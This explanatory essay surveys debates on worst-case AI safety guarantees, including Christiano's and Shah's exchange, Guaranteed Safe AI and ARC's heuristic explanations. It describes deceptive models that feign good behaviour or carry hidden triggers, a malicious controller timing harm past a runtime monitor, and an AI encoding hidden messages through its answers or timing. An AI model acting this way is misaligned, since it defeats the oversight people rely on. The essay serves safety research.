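# Semi-formal arguments and guarantees for the worst-case safety of AI systems

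## Being safe in the worst case and knowing it

The worst-case performance of an AI system is how badly it behaves on the input where it behaves worst, rather than on average. The idea comes from computer science. It matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because a sufficiently capable system could do irreversible harm in very few actions. A system may be safe on every input without anyone being able to know it. A mathematical proof, a strong argument that stops short of proof, or accumulated evidence from tests and use could make that knowledge possible. Researchers disagree about which of these anyone can get for a modern neural network, and about how much of it is needed for safety.

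In an exchange of comments in January 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained why he hoped for worst-case guarantees, meaning proofs that a stated property holds for every input within stated assumptions. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, replied that developers might well achieve worst-case safety but would find it very hard to know that they had.

### Average case and worst case

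Sorting a list is the textbook example. A comment on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* points out that nearly every sorting algorithm does best on a list that is already in order, while the worst list differs between algorithms. The same comment describes quantile-case performance, a measure between the average and the worst case. Engineers who run large websites call it percentile latency, the delay that, say, 99 percent of requests stay under.

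A percentile is a reasonable guarantee for a website's response time, because the slowest one percent of requests only annoy a few visitors. But suppose an AI system answers ten million requests a day, and one answer in a billion is catastrophic, meaning so harmful that a single occurrence is unacceptable. The system produces three or four catastrophes a year, even though its average and every percentile anyone would normally compute look excellent.

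*Learning with catastrophes* (paulfchristiano, 2019), which Christiano first published in 2016, defines a catastrophe as an event too bad to allow even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He models the problem by scoring a learning system separately on the probability that it fails catastrophically and on the total reward it earns if it does not, so no amount of reward can offset a catastrophe.

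The overseer is the person, system or combination of both that judges whether an output is acceptable. In Christiano's model, the overseer reads a transcript of what the system observed and did, and marks it as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible and ones it should be able to handle. A human can oversee a weak system, but a powerful one might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a human. Christiano therefore wanted the overseer to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system it judges.

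Shah's comment under that text shows why the overseer has to look at decisions. If the overseer looked only at outcomes, and the environment could do anything computable, some environments would cause a catastrophe whatever the system did, so no system could pass. Shah suspected that the workable version of the test is whether the system's actions were knowably going to cause something bad. That is a narrower guarantee than "nothing terrible will ever happen", and it is the one to have in mind when reading about worst-case safety in this literature.

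Developers may be unable to train a system until its mistakes go away, for two reasons that Daniel Ziegler, discussing training for very high reliability in episode 17 of the podcast AXRP (2022), credited Christiano with distinguishing. First, oversight is hard, because people may be unable to tell a good action from a bad one and so cannot give a useful training signal. Second, the stakes may be high, because a very capable system could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe within a few actions. When stakes are low, no single mistake matters much and developers can keep collecting new data and retraining, but when stakes are high, they may have no chance to retrain after a mistake.

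Rewarding safe behaviour during training gives only an average-case guarantee. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which grew out of work that Christiano mentored at OpenAI, adds that this guarantee holds only while inputs come from the same distribution as in training. Highly capable systems are not automatically reliable either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which are superhuman in their narrow domain but highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately looks for inputs that make them fail. It raises the concern that worst-case robustness will continue to lag behind average-case capability.

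In this section, "worst case" means the worst input to one particular system. Christiano's writing also uses the phrase in a second sense that is easy to confuse with this one. In *My research methodology*, he wants training methods that avoid serious misalignment however the empirical facts about neural networks turn out, so the worst case is the least favorable way the world might be.

### Christiano's case for hope

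Christiano finished a PhD in 2017 and then worked on alignment at OpenAI, as he told AXRP (2021). He later moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). On February 1, 2018, he published a post about how machine learning might achieve good worst-case performance, describing himself as an outsider to the techniques he was surveying. He thought the difficulty of achieving such performance was one of the most likely reasons why aligning systems built by present-day methods might turn out to be impossible.

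Christiano's hope depends on ruling out only malign failures, not every failure. In a benign failure, the system is merely incompetent. It handles a novel situation badly, behaving erratically or letting an attacker exploit it. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but uses its intelligence to cause harm in pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Christiano thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Malign failures seemed to him less likely to begin with, and perhaps avoidable on every input.

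Christiano admitted that the line between incompetence and working against a person can blur. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, a powerful search will optimize for the wrong target, and an error of incompetence becomes one that works against the person. He hoped to keep the distinction clear by training systems for corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept human correction and help people stay in control) rather than optimal behaviour, but he called this hope highly speculative.

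In the discussion of paulfchristiano's catastrophe model, Shah at first wondered whether corrigibility might make worst-case work unnecessary, since even a modestly capable corrigible system would know enough to avoid catastrophes. Wei Dai answered that the work is needed to get a corrigible system at all, because without it developers could end up with a system that looks corrigible on the training inputs but turns malign after deployment. Shah agreed. Good behaviour in training therefore cannot by itself show that a system has the disposition that would make it safe.

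Christiano's other source of hope was an overseer significantly smarter than the model in training. He wanted to create one through amplification, in which a person works with many AI assistants to reach better judgments than they could alone. He suspected that earlier pessimism about reliability came partly from picturing models much smarter than their overseers. A strong overseer makes the goal fairly concrete, namely to find a model that never gives an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophic. He listed three families of techniques for finding such a model.

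- Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model fail and then training the model on them. Usually a second AI system, the adversary, does the searching. If it finds nothing, developers hope that there is nothing to find, and the obvious trouble is that it may have missed something.
- Verification means producing a checkable certificate that no input makes a system violate its specification, which is a precise statement of the property the system is supposed to have. Certificates are very hard to produce for models that do anything interesting. It is also unclear what the specification should be.
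- Transparency covers methods for reading what a model is computing from its internal workings. Christiano argued that a malign failure needs intelligence, and that training builds intelligence only into parts of a model that do something on the training inputs. The machinery behind a malign failure should therefore be running during training, where someone could spot it.

All of this looked very difficult to him, but he saw no convincing deal-breaker and thought the techniques could make up for one another's weaknesses.

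### The reply

The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, republished the post in January 2019, and Rohin Shah left a long comment beneath it. Nearly the same text appears as "Rohin's opinion" in *Alignment Newsletter #43* (Shah, 2019), which summarised the post under its title, *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*. 80,000 Hours has since introduced Shah on its podcast as head of alignment and safety for artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, so the doubts come from someone who takes the field seriously.

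He wrote that an adversary has to find every way a system could fail, because any one of them could lead to a catastrophe. An adversary with enough extra information might succeed, but it seemed to him "very hard to knowably meet this standard", which would require a strong argument that the adversary's search will find all of the potential problems.

Shah called the specification problem a deal-breaker for verification unless other methods can help, since nobody can write down a good specification of what people want. He thought transparency adds safety without guaranteeing it, because there is probably no guarantee that the tools would show every possible failure in a form that people could understand. He was glad to see research on all three techniques, which he expected to remove some failures. But Christiano seemed to want a "semi-formal strong argument" that worst-case performance would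 be good, and Shah did not see the reasons for optimism about that.

Shah objected that verification methods assume fast and unlimited access to the specification, whereas consulting an overseer's judgment takes substantial resources. Christiano answered that if the specification takes somewhat more resources to run than the model, verification should only take somewhat more as well. Shah then raised the number of consultations, which he guessed would exceed the number needed for training by orders of magnitude, and by more in more complex environments. Christiano replied that this need not be so if the property is easy and the task is hard. A property is easy if, for example, a random model already has it, or if some model close to any given model has it. A task is hard if learning it takes up almost all of the model's capacity. In such a case, checking the property might add little to the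 resources needed for training. Shah agreed that his point was not a clear obstruction.

On the other detail, Shah had misread the transparency argument as assuming that AI systems will not generalise well beyond their training data. Christiano said he did not assume this, and claimed only that the intelligent parts of a model must do something on the training inputs, because they became intelligent only through pressure to perform well on those inputs. Shah reread the section and accepted this.

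Shah conceded both points that Christiano addressed, but Christiano did not address the closing remark. His replies usefully remove some reasons for thinking that the techniques must fail, but having no known obstruction is far from having an argument that a particular system has no catastrophic inputs. Shah had asked for such an argument, and the thread ends without one.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

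Meeting a standard knowably means meeting it and having an argument strong enough to justify believing so. Being confident that a system is safe may be much harder than having decent odds that it is. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* gives the example of scheming, where an AI system feigns good behaviour while it pursues other goals. Someone might reasonably put the chance that scheming is no problem at 80 percent and still find it very hard to determine whether the actual system falls in that 80 percent.

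The claim that no input makes a given system produce a catastrophic output is true or false regardless of what anyone believes. A proof shows that the claim follows from stated assumptions, and it covers every input that satisfies them, including inputs nobody has imagined. A semi-formal argument also has explicit premises and steps, but some of them are well supported without being proved. A record of tests without failure covers only the inputs tried, and applying it to other inputs requires assuming that they resemble the tried ones. ARC has built a research programme around the working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

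A toy example illustrates the difference between being safe in the worst case and knowing it. A filter reads a 40-bit string, so it has 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. From each input it computes a 60-bit internal value. If that value equals one particular forbidden value, the filter fails catastrophically; otherwise it works perfectly. The claim to settle is that no input produces the forbidden value.

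An engineer tests the filter on a million randomly sampled inputs and sees no failures. If exactly one of the 2⁴⁰ possible inputs is bad, the chance that the tests would have hit it is a million divided by 2⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 million. Passing the tests is therefore almost no evidence about whether there is a bad input. Standard statistics does support the weaker conclusion, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about three inputs in a million are bad, but that still allows about 3.3 million bad inputs.

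For someone who knows nothing else about the filter, its test record is a poor guide even to ordinary use. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives a simple model in which each run independently has the same unknown probability of being acceptable, and every value of that probability is equally likely before testing. After N acceptable runs, the chance of at least one unacceptable run among the next M is M/(N + M + 1). After a million clean tests, the filter therefore has about an even chance of failing at least once in the next million uses. Testing is reassuring only if the tests greatly outnumber the uses and the uses are random draws like the tests. The second condition fails when someone who has learned the bad input sends it deliberately.

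Now leave the tests aside and reason about how the filter works. There are 2⁶⁰ possible internal values. If nothing connects the forbidden value with the way the filter computes, each input has a chance of 2⁻⁶⁰ of landing on it. Multiplying by the number of inputs gives the expected number of bad inputs:

2⁴⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

The chance that at least one bad input exists cannot be larger than the expected number of them, so there is probably none. (For the tests, "one in a million" was the chance of finding a bad input that exists, while here it is the chance that one exists at all. The two figures match only because of the sizes in the example.) This conclusion doesn't require running the filter. The same calculation would give the opposite result for 60-bit inputs, because the expected number would be one and a bad input would be more likely than not.

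This is a heuristic argument, a semi-formal argument that assumes no hidden structure until someone points some out. The assumption is modest here, because the internal values of different inputs don't have to be independent. Expected numbers add up either way. But each value does have to be as good as random with respect to the forbidden one, and a planted trigger violates this condition. Suppose the programmer picked an input, computed its internal value, and wrote that value into the code as the forbidden one. A bad input would then certainly exist, so the argument's conclusion would be false even though the multiplication is still correct. The million random tests would still pass, barring a one-in-a-million stroke of luck.

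The possibility of a trigger also limits how confident the argument can make anyone. A person who gives even a one percent chance to the story about the programmer should put the chance of a bad input at about one percent, because the 2⁻²⁰ is negligible by comparison. Almost all of the remaining doubt concerns the premise. That doubt is hard to dismiss for a trained network, since training has extensively adjusted its parameters to look good to its developers and, as ARC says, quite possibly to fool them. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes how a trigger could exist without a programmer. A deceptive model could misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored, so no adversary could produce the trigger during training. ARC accepts that arguments of this kind can fail badly, but claims that whenever one does,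 there is some structure behind the failure and a better argument that takes that structure into account.

A proof would exclude the trigger along with every other bad input. For the filter, checking every input would be enough. At a million inputs per second, a computer would get through all 2⁴⁰ of them in under 13 days, and if none failed, that would be a proof. There might also be a shorter proof. If the last bit of the internal value is always 0 and the forbidden value ends in 1, the two can never match, whatever the programmer intended. For a language model, checking every input is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments in which such models read text, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of a hundred tokens, so a proof would have to use the model's structure. The filter is also easier to check because its one forbidden value is known and written down, while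 nobody has a comparable line of code for what makes a language model's output catastrophic.

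## The view that confidence requires proof

In August 2019, alignment researchers discussed the belief that people need proof-level guarantees, or something close to them, before building powerful AI, which one of them kept hearing in conversation. The researcher who opened the thread thought this could mean two things. The normative claim is that building without such guarantees would be irresponsible, given how bad extinction is and how plausible it is that AI could cause it. The empirical claim is that building without them makes a catastrophe nearly inevitable.

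Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe without a proof at 5 percent rejects the empirical claim but may still think that 5 percent is far too high. The researcher had met people who at first agreed with the empirical claim but, after more discussion, turned out to hold only the normative one. The researcher rejected the empirical claim and was unsure about the normative one, since building powerful AI sooner might reduce other risks to human survival. Shah gave one reason for rejecting the empirical claim in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, where he said he expected AI systems to fail in survivable ways before they fail in fatal ones.

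One participant believed the empirical claim outright, and another thought a catastrophe without proofs was neither inevitable nor unlikely. The closest published statement that anyone in the thread found came from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote in 2012 that an AI might work if its makers prove that it stays stable while modifying itself, but that with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed". He thought proof was necessary but by no means sufficient. The property he had in mind is much narrower than "running this system will be beneficial", which nobody in the thread knew how to state formally. Christiano had argued at length against even this narrower demand, because he expected any human-level reasoner to handle stable self-improvement correctly.

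### Why ask for a proof

The participant who believed the empirical claim compared a powerful AI to an unfriendly genie. A person words a wish carefully, has an intuitive argument that the wording is safe, and tests it on a few imagined cases. The genie is smarter and searches everything the wording allows, so it finds loopholes the person never thought to test. A weaker genie is safer only to the extent that it cannot reach the terrible outcomes, and this weakness also limits how difficult a wish it can grant.

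This is a good argument against relying on a few tests that people think up. It is a weaker argument for proof, because it hardly applies to other kinds of evidence, such as tools for reading a system's reasoning. It also assumes that the AI is optimizing hard for some target, and the researcher who opened the thread doubted that this is any more true of future systems than of people.

A participant who defended the normative claim wanted a small set of assumptions, each very likely to be true, that together guarantee there will be no catastrophic failure. This is more modest than asking for a proof that the AI will do good. The standard deliberately requires a strong argument for switching a system on, while even a rough argument that it is dangerous is reason enough to leave it off.

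The number of assumptions behind a proof matters. If five assumptions each have a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 percent, whether or not they are independent. With fifty such assumptions, the upper bound rises to 50 percent, so even a flawless proof from them would provide little assurance.

The participant with the weaker version of the empirical claim wanted the assumptions to come from a mathematical model of the particular AI, with measurements to fill in the model's parameters. The measurements could come from experiments on algorithms, neuroscience, the study of evolution, and physics. A proof would show that the AI is safe within the model, and ideally a further proof would connect the model to the actual code.

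The proof could also rely on conjectures that mathematicians trust, such as P≠NP, which says roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. P≠NP is still open, and in June 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) told would-be provers that they would fail even at questions that should be "galactically simpler". A proof that relies on P≠NP guarantees safety only if the conjecture is true, but everyone knows exactly what they are assuming. In another discussion, a commenter was willing to turn on an AI that is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true, even without a proof of the conjecture. A theorem of the form "if X, then this system is safe" helps whenever people are much more confident of X than they were of the system's safety.

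The believer in the empirical claim then argued that proofs matter mainly as evidence of understanding. Someone who knows why a sorting algorithm works already has most of the proof, so if nobody can prove anything about a system, probably nobody understands it well enough to predict whether it is safe.

Engineers in other fields show their understanding through safety factors. They make a beam twice as strong as necessary, or give a wire twice the current capacity. An AI developer does not know which number to double. On this account, engineers expect a design to be safe because they understand its principles, and they test it to catch simple mistakes, like mixed-up units, or effects they overlooked, like wind on a bridge. The researcher who opened the thread objected that makers of cars and rockets get most of their confidence from crash tests and wind tunnels, and that notions like deception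 may be impossible to define precisely enough for a proof.

If proofs matter mainly as a sign of understanding, an equally reliable sign could replace them. In its technical agenda, MIRI asked for a formal understanding of what problem a system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. That demand is very strict, but a strong argument with a few unproved steps might come close to meeting it.

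### Guaranteed Safe AI

The participants in 2019 had no particular design to defend. David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, and his colleagues described a family of designs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In these designs, a powerful AI system does not act on the world directly. Its outputs first have to pass through an arrangement with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, which predicts what would happen as a result of a given output.
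- The safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model, or works out how likely it is to do so.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the paper's co-authors less than a year later, explains and defends the approach. The co-author largely accepts Zac Hatfield-Dodds's point, made in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model, the numbers that training adjusts. Guaranteed Safe AI does not require this, because a trusted checker only has to examine the model's actual outputs.

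Another co-author, Steve Omohundro, in *All of Steve_Omohundro's Comments + Replies*, welcomed this defence and described the checker as a gatekeeper. The AI may run any computation, but it must submit a proof with each solution, and checking a proof takes little computation. Omohundro also comes close to the empirical claim of 2019. He thinks a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness. The defence claims only that the approach deserves serious investment. The 2024 paper is closer to the normative claim, since it would require developers of sufficiently risky systems to supply evidence that justifies high confidence, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must.

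The guarantees vary in strength. A yes-or-no proof might establish that two subsystems never run at the same time. A sound bound sets an upper limit on a probability, such as at most a 1 percent chance that a component exceeds 15 °C while it operates. The 2024 paper places such bounds at levels 8 and 9 on its scale of assurance. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier's estimate would reach a correct bound if the computation ran long enough. Someone who stops the computation early cannot fully trust the estimate, because it may leave out an important possibility.

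The world model has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, but it doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is vague, but it is sound if the temperature does stay below 50 degrees.

### One guarantee, from premises to conclusion

Suppose an AI system runs the cooling in a warehouse whose contents spoil above 15 °C. The owners do not trust it, so they install a backup cooler and a small program that reads a thermometer once a minute. If the reading is 13.5 °C or higher, the program takes control away from the AI and starts the backup. It returns control once the reading falls below 13.5 °C, but after the tenth takeover the backup stays on permanently. The owners want to prove that the warehouse has at most a 1 percent chance of ever exceeding 15 °C.

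They assume that the temperature starts below 13.5 °C and never rises by more than half a degree a minute, whatever the AI does. They also assume that the backup takes two minutes to start, that the temperature stops rising once it runs, and that it fails to start at most once in a thousand attempts. The thermometer must also be accurate, and the program must work as designed.

The proof starts one minute before a takeover, when the temperature is below 13.5 °C. At the takeover it is therefore below 14 °C. It can rise by at most one more degree while the backup starts, so it stays below 15 °C unless the backup fails to start. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one failed start is at most 10 × 1/1,000, or 1 percent.

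The proof assumes nothing about the AI's competence or intentions. This is a simple version of what the defence of Guaranteed Safe AI calls a black-box simplex architecture, in which the advanced controller only has to stay where a more conservative one can still recover. But every premise could be false:

- Someone might leave a door open on a hot day, or the AI might find a setting that pumps heat inwards, so that the temperature rises faster than half a degree a minute.
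- The failure rate of the backup comes from tests. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 starts without a failure. Those starts also have to resemble the real ones, and the AI influences when the real ones happen. It could force a takeover during a power cut.
- A formal proof could cover the program's code, but the chip it runs on may be defective and the thermometer may be wrong.
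- The specification only mentions temperature. Damp could ruin the goods at 10 °C without contradicting the theorem.

The owners could make the first premise safer by allowing for a faster rise in temperature. If the temperature can rise by r degrees a minute, the program has to take over at 15 − 3r degrees, to cover the minute between readings and the two minutes of starting. That is 9 °C for a rise of 2 degrees a minute. For 5 degrees a minute it is 0 °C, so in any normal warehouse the AI would never be in control, and the guarantee would be sound but useless. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this happens in realistic cases, and called it "risible" to claim that sound models tight enough to be useful are feasible.

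Defenders would add a runtime monitor, which compares the observations with the model and switches to the backup when they disagree. Suppose the temperature starts rising by 0.8 degrees a minute. The monitor switches in time if the temperature was 10 °C beforehand, but if it was just under 13.5 °C, it reaches about 15.9 °C before the backup is running, and a malicious controller would wait for that moment.

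Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But if a guarantee has uncertain premises, people have a good reason to monitor them. He is right, though, that the word "guarantee" suggests more than the method delivers, and one researcher who works on Guaranteed Safe AI called the name a misnomer for the same reason. This researcher values the proofs because they confine errors to two gaps, one between the model and the world and the other between the specification and the world.

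Proofs about how an AI will turn out after training have the same weakness. In the discussion that produced the Goldbach example, a commenter imagined a team with a computer-checked proof that its training process yields a corrigible system. In this scenario, the proof's equations assume infinitely small training steps, but real steps have a finite size, and at one sensitive point this difference sends the model down a different path, with fatal results. Another participant replied that such a team has chosen its premises badly, and that it should start with weak premises that obviously hold and test each theorem in practice before building on it.

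### Dickson's critique and the reply

Andrew Dickson, whose critique the defence answers in detail, argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Nobody has the kind of proof that advocates want for any physically deployed system. He wrote that if such proofs were remotely practical, they would be worth so much money that several examples would come to mind at once.

Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the lander's onboard software had no bugs that would make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what the software would do on a computer with a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes around a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate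 from about 50 percent to about 40.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* grants that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect. Its author replies that a sound model still supports useful conclusions about the world, and that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions, which this one at least makes explicit. The author thus accepts Dickson's literal point but disputes its importance. The warehouse owners have no proof that their goods will keep, but they have a short list of things to check, which they would not get from watching the AI behave well for a month.

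Dickson read advocates as promising failure rates of zero, and would have objected less if they had promised only rough estimates. The author calls this a false choice, since a sound bound of 1 percent on the failure rate is neither. Omohundro answered Dickson by pointing to engineering handbooks, which contain precise equations for bearings, gears and springs, along with measured values such as the viscosity of lubricants. That is a fair answer for machine parts, but the equations and values come partly from experiments, so they support the premises of a guarantee as ordinary empirical evidence.

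Dickson also argued that a model needs complete data about the present state of whatever it describes. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain. The author replies that only exact predictions require such data, and that showing that a quantity will stay below a limit can take far less data.

The two sides disagree most concretely about machines that synthesize DNA. Dickson thought a proof of safety would require predicting whether a virus would harm a person, and therefore simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells, possibly for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The author would use an easier test, checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and would treat every sequence that passes as unable to infect people. Because this model is cautious,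 it would wrongly flag some useful gene therapies. Omohundro wants to prove even less, only that the machine cannot make any sequence missing from a biosafety board's list of permitted ones.

Each of these claims is easier to prove than the one before, but relies more on assumptions outside the proof. Dickson had already noted that a sequence could do harm by being inserted directly into human DNA, which a test for viral entry would miss. The safety of Omohundro's version depends entirely on the board's list. These narrower proofs do not show that a sequence is harmless, but they would still be useful, because a machine that provably sticks to a good list would stop many attacks.

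Dickson also doubted that anyone could verify that the machine in front of them is the one a proof describes, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. The author proposes cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, but admits that people would also have to trust the hardware.

The author does not defend some of the positions Dickson attacks. Dickson said nobody should expect chatbots with proofs that they will never misinform, and the author agrees that natural language is too open a domain. The approach suits problems that science already understands well, such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. It also assumes that the AI cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and about the dangers of current or near-future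 AI when asked why it matters.

The complaint has merit, because a capable AI could also cause harm by manipulating the people who read its answers. To limit this, the author suggests proving both that an answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys one bit of information. If there were 1,000 acceptable answers, its choice would convey about ten bits, enough to begin encoding a hidden message. A commenter pointed out that the AI could also signal through how long it takes or how much energy it uses, and that nobody knows how many bits a person can safely receive.

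### How far the programme has come

In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple (davidad) called OAA, an earlier agenda of his, "only about 30% likely to work in time" and said he would love humanity to have a more feasible plan. He described OAA as a research agenda and a story about how to combine the results, which falls short of an engineering plan.

The British research funder ARIA pays for much of the work through its Safeguarded AI programme. Part of the programme funds a modelling language that can express several kinds of uncertainty, including cases where even the probabilities are unknown. In the discussion of the defence, Hatfield-Dodds called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware", but said he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose a bet he had made. A more sympathetic commenter agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but thought the criticism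 unfair so soon after the 2024 paper and expected the projects funded by ARIA and others to serve as tests. *What's the deal with evals*, an issue of a newsletter that follows the field, suggests that a first demonstration could automate a well-understood area of mechanical engineering further than it is today, with certified results.

Advocates always expected AI to do much of the work. The defence cites a rise from 26 to 63 percent in one year on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, and by late 2026 AI systems had gone far beyond that level. This supports their forecast but does not refute Dickson, who granted that AI would help prove theorems. He doubted that it would help enough with modelling and specification before it became dangerous. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, and he did not think that adding many AI systems of only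 expert ability would obviously change the result.

The author expects AI assistants to help there too, by proposing parts of a world model and generating surprising examples that expose mistakes in a specification. People would still have to be able to audit the result, because a mistaken or scheming assistant could otherwise write its errors into the premises, and the verifier would then produce a valid proof of the wrong claim. This audit could take just as long even if proofs required almost no effort to produce.

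## The view that a strong argument short of proof is attainable

Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI check a network's outputs because nobody can prove much about its weights. ARC, which Christiano now leads, wants to reason about the weights without requiring proof. Its researchers hope to do for a real network what the multiplication did for the 40-bit filter. An algorithm would write an argument roughly as large as the network, and the researchers could use it to calculate how often the network would cause a catastrophe that nobody has seen it cause.

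### Why ARC gave up on proofs

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, for which the proof must assume the worst case.

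Suppose that 10,000 minor influences each push an output up or down by 0.01. A proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which would move the output by 100. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. A proof of the smaller figure would have to show that the influences mostly cancel.

Proving that something lacks structure is notoriously hard. ARC's examples include the digits of π and cryptographic hash functions. Hardly anyone doubted that each digit appears a tenth of the time in π, but a proof seemed out of reach. Hash functions' outputs look random, but no one has been able to prove that they behave that way.

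ARC tried the alternative on a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that picks the largest of several numbers. Other researchers had already proved lower bounds on this model's accuracy. ARC followed roughly the same analysis but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy. However, an estimate can be too high or too low, whereas the accuracy cannot fall below a proved bound.

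### The presumption of independence

ARC also calls its heuristic arguments heuristic explanations. These arguments rely mainly on the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to formalize in 2022. The estimator treats two quantities as unrelated unless a connection between them is known.

Suppose a circuit outputs TRUE when x₁ and x₂ are both true and x₂ and x₃ are both true. With random inputs, each pair is true a quarter of the time, so treating the pairs as independent gives a 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs TRUE. But x₂ appears in both pairs, so only three inputs have to be true and the correct probability is 1/8. The estimate of 1/16 contained no arithmetical mistake and was reasonable until someone noticed the shared input.

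Philosophers call this kind of argument defeasible, because new information can overturn its conclusion even if everything in the argument so far was true. A heuristic estimate can rise, fall and rise again as people find more structure in the circuit. By contrast, a proof that the answer is 1/8 can be overturned only if one of its premises turns out to be false.

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks already rely on arguments short of proof. In one image network, researchers found a neuron that detects curves and feeds a later curve detector. They assume that no undiscovered "anti-curve detector" cancels the connection. To prove this, they would have to check every other neuron, but the assumption is reasonable as long as nobody has found such a detector.

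ARC hopes to make its conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure. A version of Shah's objection to adversarial training applies here, because a search for structure can miss something just as a search for bad inputs can. ARC at least has a way to measure how much an explanation leaves out.

### Counting the surprise

ARC's measure, surprise accounting, adds two numbers, both in bits:

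total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. An explanation contains one bit of surprise for every two-way choice that must "just happen" to come out a particular way. The remaining surprise depends on how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who accepts the explanation. These two amounts of surprise correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound but, unlike those, they can be added together.

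ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves each contain seven AND or OR gates arranged as a tree, and both halves take the same eight inputs. A final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip, so the total is 256 bits.

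The final gate is an OR. It could as easily have been an AND, so specifying this takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

The next pattern concerns the NOT gates. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. For the eight pairs of inputs in the first layer, exactly one of the pair passes through a NOT gate. For the seven later pairs, either both do or neither does. Noting this costs 15 bits. It implies that the two halves tend to disagree:

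- In the first layer, each input is the exact opposite of its counterpart, a correlation of −1.
- If two corresponding gates are of different types, one AND and one OR, their outputs are opposite again. If they are of the same type, their outputs agree half the time and the correlation disappears. Someone who has not looked at the gate types expects each case half the time, so the correlation halves with each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125.
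- An OR gate outputs FALSE only if both its inputs are false. With a correlation of −0.125 this happens a little less often than before, and the chance of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125.

That leaves about 91.17 bits, so 15 bits of extra explanation have saved only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise.

The last pattern, which makes the earlier one worthwhile, is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Describing this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The correlation then never fades, and the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two outputs is therefore always true, so no surprise remains.

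| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The OR gate and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All of the above and the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The leftover bits are useful as a warning to keep looking. Someone who stopped at the final OR gate would have to believe in a coincidence with a chance of one in 2¹⁰⁶. The total can also show when to stop. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its exact opposite, and joined the two with an OR. Producing the bottom half and the final gate by luck would require getting 23 two-way choices right. The explanation also takes 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one.

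In this example the best explanation is a proof. But for a cryptographic hash function, ARC expects that nobody can do better than treating the output as random.

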